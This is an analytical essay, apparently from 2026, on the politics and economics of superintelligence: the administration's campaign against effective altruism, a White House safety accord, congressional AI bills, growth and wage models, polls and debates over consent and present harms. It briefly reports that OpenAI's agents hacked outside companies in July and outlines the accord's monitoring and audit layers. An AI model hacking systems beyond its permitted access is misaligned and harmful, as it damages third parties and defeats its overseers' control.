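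The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. His under secretary, Emil Michael, called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, said organisations linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that would handicap American companies. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also reports that officials were portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

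Sacks is right that effective altruists have had a lot of influence. Their donors have paid for AI safety research for years, and many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies. But this record fits poorly with a plan to hold AI back. The movement's best-known grant in the field went to OpenAI, and one effective altruist, Barnett, co-founded Mechanize. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Knowing who paid for an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. The same applies when AI investors pay for arguments against regulation.

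Forlini reports that fear of losing ground to China motivates the administration, as does fear that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. A crash would hurt many people who have never thought about superintelligence, so the risk of one counts against slowing down. But if the danger from AI is real, that risk is a poor reason to continue, and a serious AI accident could also cause a crash.

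Critics think the attacks are meant to discredit worries about AI before Congress acts on them. If so, the attacks don't seem to have worked yet, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for the "responsible pacing of AI". The next day, the Security Council discussed AI, and Altman and Amodei asked it for international oversight. The disagreement came days before Trump was to meet Xi in New York (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

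Trump's objection to a world authority partly overlaps with the views of Verdon and Buterin, who also fear what people might do with the power to switch off AI. An international body would include governments that Americans did not elect and do not trust. This is a strong argument against giving one agency control over the world's computers, but a much weaker one against two countries inspecting each other. The United States took part in mutual arms inspections for decades without giving up any control over its own arsenal.

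Trump also said that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had claimed global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. According to Borenstein, he was referring to a 2018 UN report, but it was about the danger of passing 1.5°C of warming, not about everyone dying. People have raised false alarms about new technologies before, which is a good reason to ask for evidence, and in this case there is some. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July, and a UN scientific panel that studied the attack warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

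The administration did plan some oversight of AI. Trump told the UN that the United States would monitor it through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The leading companies had already met officials at the White House in August and accepted a voluntary framework for government review of their most advanced models. The government kept its rules private, which annoyed smaller AI companies, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

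### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said Trump was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". The new term covers even spam filters, so its adoption is not evidence that AI has overtaken people.

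The same day Trump and senior executives from six companies (OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of safety checks:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
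2. An internal team that tests whether the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The White House's industry accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties, though the signatories accept that governments may later turn it into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

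There is a decent case for this approach. Companies understand their own systems better than officials do, and six of them agreed to outside audits within weeks, whereas Congress might have taken years. But according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Altman was presenting new products that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its legal powers gave it little control once the staff opposed it.

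Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord covers part of the first of his three steps, outside evaluation, but not the other two, agreed limits on speed and an understanding with authoritarian states.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The accord could still make the race safer. If audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the 75% scenario would fall to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not offset some of the safety gain by going faster. The same share would bring the risk down to 4% under a common rule on speed.

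People outside the industry are now pressing for such a rule too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a new public campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Three bills in Congress

In mid-September, three senators had their own AI bills. John Kennedy wanted a kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that their colleagues expected none of the bills to advance. Kennedy and Hawley are Republicans and Sanders votes with the Democrats, so the dispute over AI doesn't follow party lines as neatly as the Pentagon's slogan suggests.

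By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
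- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

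Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the race that Gan describes, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those measures would start in the summer of 2028. Amodei thinks dangerous systems may arrive well before then. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their bills again. The bills would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

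The administration has become stricter in practice than its rhetoric suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to model releases. The White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

### Are accelerationists losing ground?

Accelerationists have also tried to influence elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its first large donors. The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had helped to defeat a few politicians sceptical of the industry, which frightened many others.

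Leicht, who is sympathetic to the industry, thinks the copy has failed. Leading the Future singled out Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who was responsible for the state's moderate AI safety law. The attacks raised his profile and brought him donations and support. Leicht admitted in April that Bores might still lose, but said this hardly mattered, because a super PAC can frighten politicians away from regulating AI only if it is clearly the cause of its targets' defeats.

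He also argues that accelerationists have used their influence to stop laws, mainly by trying to block state laws without offering a federal replacement, and so have said little about what good rules would look like. When an accident or an election finally forces Congress to act, he thinks other people will write the rules. He expects populists on both the left and the right to run against AI in the 2028 presidential primaries, and moderates to abandon the industry if it gives them nothing to defend. He recommends that soon after the 2026 midterm elections, accelerationists support a real law that includes outside oversight and help for workers, and fund moderates who back it.

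The autumn's events fit Leicht's forecast fairly well. A year earlier, accelerationists hoped to block state laws, but none of the three main bills now does so. Their allies in the White House, who had opposed new rules, now set deadlines for audits. However, Congress has passed nothing. Leicht assumes that accelerationists care about the laws of 2028 and later, but those who expect superintelligence by then could consider two more years without a law a complete success.

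### Which claims survive

Rivalry between states probably brings superintelligence closer, because a country that fears defeat spends more on AI and does fewer safety checks, although a bad accident or a political backlash could delay it. Rivalry doesn't affect whether people can build superintelligence or whether the outcome can be very good.

Rivalry weakens the claim that a good outcome is likely, at least for those who rely on developers being careful. How careful a developer can be depends on its rivals, and one with only a short lead over a hated rival can take very little care. Someone who thinks, as the young Yudkowsky did, that every superintelligence will be good has no reason to fear a race. Everyone else still faces a problem even if alignment is perfect, because a state could use an obedient superintelligence to dominate the others.

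Rivalry between states most weakens the belief's claim that humanity benefits if advanced AI arrives sooner. The argument about China concerns which country gets there first. If the United States and China both doubled their speed, neither would gain on the other, and both would have half as long to make their systems safe. Rivalry is therefore a reason for one country not to slow down alone unless it can get a deal it can verify, but it is not a reason for both countries to speed up.

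## How large would the economic gains be, and who would receive them?

Governments and companies are racing to build superintelligence partly because they expect it to make them rich, and Altman and Amodei say it can make everyone else rich too. Their promise of abundance combines two predictions, that the economy will produce far more and that most people will get a good share of it. Output could grow tenfold and most people could still become poorer if the owners of the machines kept nearly all of it.

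### Can automated research make growth explode?

Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* sets out Kurzweil's economic argument. Incomes rise mainly because people become more productive, they become more productive mainly because technology improves, and an AI that can do AI research will be able to improve itself. Whether growth then gets faster and faster depends on how much new technology a given amount of research produces. Economists often describe this with an equation, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this version:

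growth rate of *A* = α × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the number of researchers and α is a constant. λ is usually below 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI. Developers gained a lot by removing duplicated text from their training data and by working out how large a model should be for a given amount of data, but they can't make either gain again.

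*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, and assumes that research effort has grown by 4% a year. Technology then improves by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4). The world needs more and more researchers to keep up that pace.

AI could change this by turning better technology into more research. If AI does all the research and *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). That rate falls toward zero if λ is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, and keeps rising if λ is larger.

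In the most favourable case for an explosion, researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). If technology starts out improving by 2% a year, it doubles in 25 years. By then it is improving twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, technology can double any number of times within 50 years. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, calls this a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. A real economy would reach physical limits before its output became infinite, so the interesting question is how much it would grow before then.

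With values of 0.75 and 2.4, automating research would not cause explosive growth if research effort only kept pace with technology. But a richer economy can also afford more computers to do research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this effect and the way progress in one field helps research in others. They find that growth explodes if the two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

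Technology could also advance rapidly without a true explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which the effective number of researchers grows about fivefold every year, because AI does the research and developers keep adding more AI. Technology would be about 50 times better by the end of that decade. At 1.25% growth a year, the same improvement would take more than 300 years.

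All of this depends heavily on β, which economists have estimated from research done by humans. Part of the reason human research gets harder is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Aghion and colleagues think AI might escape that problem, since it could absorb far more knowledge than a person can. But if research is getting harder because the easy discoveries are running out, AI would be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

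### Bottlenecks

Suppose a report takes ten hours to produce, and AI makes nine of those hours' work instant. Each report then takes one hour, so output per hour rises tenfold. It can't rise any further, however capable the AI becomes, because the last hour of work takes as long as before. If the AI does its nine hours of work ten times faster instead of instantly, each report takes 1.9 hours and output rises only about fivefold.

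Whole economies have bottlenecks too. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. If an economy needs both, power stations will eventually slow its growth. A superintelligence that thought infinitely fast might therefore add little to output, unless it also found ways to speed up physical work.

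Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much this matters. They suppose that AI does a share *s* of the economy's work for free and in unlimited quantity, while everything else stays the same. Output is then

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times what it was. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can use more of one kind of work in place of another. If σ is close to 0, it hardly can, just as extra tyres don't make up for a missing engine. If σ is 1 or more, making a single task free is enough to make output infinite. The table applies the formula to three cases.

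| Work that AI makes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times today's | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (one-third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of all work | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, so they expect free cognitive work to raise output by just under a fifth, far short of abundance. But the calculation assumes that the people who used to do that work stay idle. If they moved to other jobs and raised the output of the rest of the economy by half, the total gain would be 78%. The gains in the right-hand column also depend heavily on σ, and nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most kinds of work.

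They also simulate the coming decades. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as the authors estimate for American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The authors had ChatGPT estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which is weak evidence for a forecast. If the true pace was half as fast, their estimate of 3.6 points falls to 0.1.

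American history seems to favour the slow forecast. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an article in which Charles Jones shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not raise that rate, nor did a roughly 100-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s. However, those inventions left a great deal of work that only people could do. Believers in the singularity expect AI to do all of that work, including research and, with robots, physical work, so past inventions can't show which forecast is right. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ largely because economists regard bottlenecks as a serious limit on growth.

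Bottlenecks might delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating nearly every link in a chain, whereas someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. Conversable Economist reports that Jones also thinks the gains in health could matter more than the gains in output; a cheap cure for cancer, for example, might hardly raise GDP.

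### Has growth taken off yet?

The economist William Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen relies on, looked in economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. If machines were starting to replace people throughout the economy, productivity should grow faster and faster, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of that capital. Nordhaus (2021) proposed six such tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and concluded that no singularity was near. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that growth would not take off until about 2100.

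The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of his tests and adds nine more. As of 1 July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of the twelve indicators were neutral, including the growth of output and of productivity. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of computing and software capital gave mild evidence of an approaching singularity. Only two indicators gave strong evidence, and one of them was capital's rising share of income. But the lab describes that rise as the continuation of a historical trend, so recent AI can't be its main cause.

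In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu forecast smaller productivity gains from AI than almost anyone else. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each task. If AI affected 5% of the economy's work and cut its cost by 13%, for instance, productivity would rise by 0.65%. He estimated a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and calculated 0.7 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti.

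Acemoglu's method is reasonable for a technology whose uses people already know. His estimate quickly became outdated because it rested on early evidence of what AI could do and how much it saved. AI systems now do tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the share of work they affect and the saving on each task should be higher than he assumed.

Even so, economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity at all. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a "harvest phase" was beginning (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He theorises that productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies that adopt a new technology see little benefit during the years they spend reorganising around it, and then the gains arrive.

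Others interpret the same year's figures differently. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of about 1.9% for productivity growth in 2025, just below the long-run average. It also cites the economist Jason Furman, who attributed roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related equipment. That spending went into building AI and does not show that using it made anyone more productive. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the year with 2009, when measured productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output grew by about 5% a year. Brynjolfsson's own lab saw no break in the trend of labour productivity growth by July. The gains may still come, as the J-curve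 predicts, but the theory is hard to test at this stage because it also predicts disappointing numbers at first.

### Who would earn the income?

Workers now receive roughly two-thirds of national income in wages and benefits, and the owners of capital (companies, buildings, machines) receive most of the rest. Workers get that share because employers need them. Once an AI system can do a $60,000 job equally well for $5,000, competition will keep companies from paying a person much more than $5,000 to do it.

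Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share, and AI could raise output while reducing labour's share. In an economy that produces 100, a 60% share gives workers 60. Tripling output would give them 75 if their share fell to 25%, but only 30 if it fell to 10%. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would greatly speed up growth and reduce labour's share, but could raise or lower wages. The effect on wages depends partly on how scarce natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

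Bottlenecks protect workers even as they hold back growth. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so that people end up doing almost nothing, and yet labour still receives about two-thirds of income. The reason is the one that made food cheap. As machines got better at farming, people spent a smaller part of their income on food and more on things that were still expensive. In this simulation, the expensive things are whatever people still do. Jones and Tonetti find three possible endings if machines keep improving at their historical rate:

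| How far automation goes | Growth in the long run | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| People always have to do a few tasks | Slows to about 0.5% a year | Approaches 100% |
| Machines get ever closer to doing everything | Speeds up for a very long time | Settles near 64% |
| Machines can do everything | Explodes | Falls to zero |

Believers in a benevolent singularity hope for the future in the bottom row, where nobody can live on a wage. Someone who promises explosive growth therefore can't also say that new jobs will appear as they always have, because any jobs that machines couldn't do would limit growth.

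### What has happened to jobs so far?

The first measurable effects seem to fall on young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap is large, but it doesn't show by itself how many jobs AI destroyed, because workers who would have gone into an exposed job may have found a different one.

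Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. Employers may be keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which a weak job market would explain better than AI does.

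The three studies are consistent with a modest effect on beginners in some countries. They can't show what superintelligence would do, because they measure tools that people still supervise, and the effect of automation can change abruptly when the last human task is automated. A delivery company whose vans drive themselves for 95% of each trip still needs a driver in every van, but it needs no drivers once the vans can drive the whole way. Small effects on employment today are therefore compatible with people later keeping most jobs or losing nearly all of them. Employment figures also don't show who will own the machines.

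### Would growth and falling prices be enough?

If income moves from wages to capital, growth alone won't move it back. In a market, people earn income from what they own and what they can do. If every investment doubles in value, someone with $1 million invested gains another million, while someone with no investments gains nothing.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, first published in February 2026) argues that developers can't expect to align AI with human well-being while they work in an economy that isn't aligned with it. Companies compete for profit and speed, which conflict with safety and fairness, and governments pursue GDP growth as a goal in itself. The paper comes from the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to aim at meeting everyone's needs within environmental limits.

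They object to effective accelerationism mainly for its "blind faith in markets", which worries them more than its faith in technology. They say accelerationists want to run a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system and ignore the need for new institutions. They also expect efficiency gains to harm the environment through what economists call the rebound effect. When a factory needs less energy to make a product, it usually sells more of the product instead of reducing its total energy use.

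They worry about the loss of satisfying work as well as lost income. They compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be those people found unsatisfying. With 2023 estimates, which account for large language models, that relationship weakens or even reverses, because AI now threatens work that people like, such as teaching and therapy.

The point about incentives agrees with the models of racing in which competitors cut back on safety. The paper is weaker when it claims that developing AI in a growth-oriented economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to predict text, solve problems and satisfy users, not to raise GDP. Governments could also cap energy use or tax pollution without giving up on growth.

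Accelerationists reply that the complaint overlooks prices. Money matters only for what it buys, they argue, so if AI and robots make nearly everything cheap, someone with a small income can live better than a rich person does now. This is why Altman can imagine GDP falling while life improves, and it fits Andreessen's argument that the public receives almost all the value of new technology. The arithmetic can work, since a person whose income halves while prices fall by 80% can buy two and a half times as much.

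But prices would not all fall together. AI can't create more land, as Conversable Economist points out, and it needs energy and raw materials. Suppose a person earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,200 of it on rent. If AI makes everything except housing free, the person can lose up to 60% of that income and be no worse off. If the income falls to $1,000, the person can't cover the rent, and wealthy AI owners who want the same land may push the rent up. Falling prices would therefore do a lot of good, but only for people who still have a way to pay for whatever stays scarce.

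### Remedies and their weaknesses

A universal basic income is the simplest way to provide that. In a country with 340 million people and an annual output of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States, a tax that raised 10% of output would give each person about $8,800 a year. If output tripled, the same tax would give each person about $26,500. If bottlenecks limited the increase in output to 20%, it would give them about $10,600. A basic income could therefore be generous without very high taxes only if the optimists are right about growth.

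O'Neill and colleagues doubt that payments are enough. They fear a "meaning vacuum" if people have money but nothing useful to do, and would rather use the gains to guarantee everyone a job doing work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support or restoring damaged land. That could suit people well as long as they are needed to do the work. If machines did it better, the jobs could feel like a pretence, except where people specifically want a human to do them.

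Redistributing income also leaves the machines with their owners, who could use their wealth to lobby against the payments. A wealth tax would reduce the owners' power as well as their income, but they can move companies and money abroad. A country without AI companies of its own has little to tax, so workers in the Philippines could lose their jobs to a system whose profits pay for a basic income in California.

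Wider ownership would address the problem more directly. Governments could buy shares in AI companies on behalf of every citizen, who would then gain automatically as capital's share of income rose. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI companies into collectively owned not-for-profit organisations, or developing AI in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. OpenAI is a warning about the not-for-profit route, since its non-profit board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. A single public laboratory would avoid conflict with investors, but it would also concentrate power, which Verdon and Buterin fear.

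With any of these remedies, people would find it much easier to win a share of the machines' income before they lose their wages than afterwards. Politicians have a reason to listen to workers, who can strike and whose taxes governments depend on, but that reason weakens as machines take over the work.

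## What moral objections do critics raise, and is the belief a religion?

People who argue about how to divide the gains from superintelligence assume that somebody will build it. Some critics object to the decision to build it, because a few companies made that decision without asking the people who would bear the risk.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, turned this objection into a demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026.

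*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who had little in common politically. They included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Daron Acemoglu, who expects far less from AI than the companies do. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, made the argument about consent: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

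The demand for public support goes further than the demand for safety. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, people could refuse it because they don't want to live in a world where nobody needs their work. The statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough, or in which countries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. Whether it would work like a permanent ban depends on how hard the two conditions are to meet. Someone who expects alignment to take many decades should expect the prohibition to last as long.

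Defenders of the companies can reply that people routinely impose risks on one another without asking, as drivers do. Most people accept the risk from driving because it is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. A 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone would expose each person to as much danger as 85 years of that road risk, and Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

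A better reply is that nobody has consented to waiting either. A patient with an incurable cancer never agreed to go without a treatment that faster AI progress might have produced. If every decision about AI needed everyone's agreement, any one person could veto it, whether a dying patient opposed to a pause or a frightened parent opposed to a launch. Many people would answer that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them, so a launch needs agreement more than a pause does. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't justify ignoring the patient.

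Unanimous consent is impossible, but people can reasonably ask for a fair way of deciding. Democracies handle most shared risks by electing governments that make rules, and American voters elected a president who opposes international control of AI. But about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States and would bear the same risk of extinction without having had a vote. Polls also suggest that most Americans don't share his hostility to slowing AI down.

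### What Americans tell pollsters

In mid-September 2026, Politico's pollster asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Asked what to do, 48% said AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

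The exact size of the majority means little, because one person might call a 1% risk "moderate" and another might use the word for a 30% risk. The choice between pausing and continuing also left out a middle option, such as slowing down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people had four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives a similar result from an October poll.

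Quinnipiac's respondents were even more united on rules, with 86% wanting companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Across several differently worded questions, most Americans want AI development to go more slowly under outside supervision. That is roughly what Amodei now asks for, but less than the Future of Life Institute wants. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he was relying on a poll in which 5% supported today's unregulated development, and the other 95% could include people who want regulation but also want their country to reach superintelligence first.

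People may also hold these opinions without caring much about them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% expected it and included AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely to prioritize AI (one in thirteen) than voters overall (one in seventeen).

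Perhaps these voters used "likely" loosely, or thought they could do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They found that people respond more to nearby harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health.

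Opinions that people hold this loosely can change for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, though both groups had seen the same technology advance. If the divide keeps growing, "strong public buy-in" may depend partly on which party is in favour.

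### Harms that are already here

Critics who study exploited labour, biased software and surveillance complain that talk of paradise and extinction draws attention away from people AI has already harmed. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train its filters. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man in 2020 because face recognition software had matched him to a shoplifter.

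*Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, urging everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives an example in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist the same year. Britain's government held a summit on AI that November. The main event dealt with extinction and AI's promise, while other questions went to a side event called the AI Fringe. The technologist Rachel Coldicutt then organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" for subjects the main agenda had left out, such as communities and power.

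Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

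Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, participants who read the warnings should have worried less about those harms than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
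|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of a distraction. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also considered immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

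Participants gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for impact, which is strange because human extinction would have a larger impact than biased hiring software. They may have used the scale to express general concern instead of comparing the two outcomes. The groups can still be compared, since they all used the same scale, but the scores are hard to interpret as judgements of how bad each outcome would be.

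The experiments are good evidence against one version of the complaint, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They don't test the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read five headlines and answered immediately. The distraction test also used warnings rather than promises of utopia, which may do more to make present harms seem justified.

Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which is easier to divide among several risks than money or time. A person can fear two things at once, but a foundation that spends $1 million on alignment can't spend the same money on auditing welfare software, and a summit has only so many hours. Their experiments didn't measure whether extinction risk has displaced present harms in research budgets, in law or on front pages, so Farrell may be right about the summit even if the public is not distracted. Researchers could check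 this by tracking whether funding and legislation to address present harms fall as funding and legislation to address extinction risk rise.

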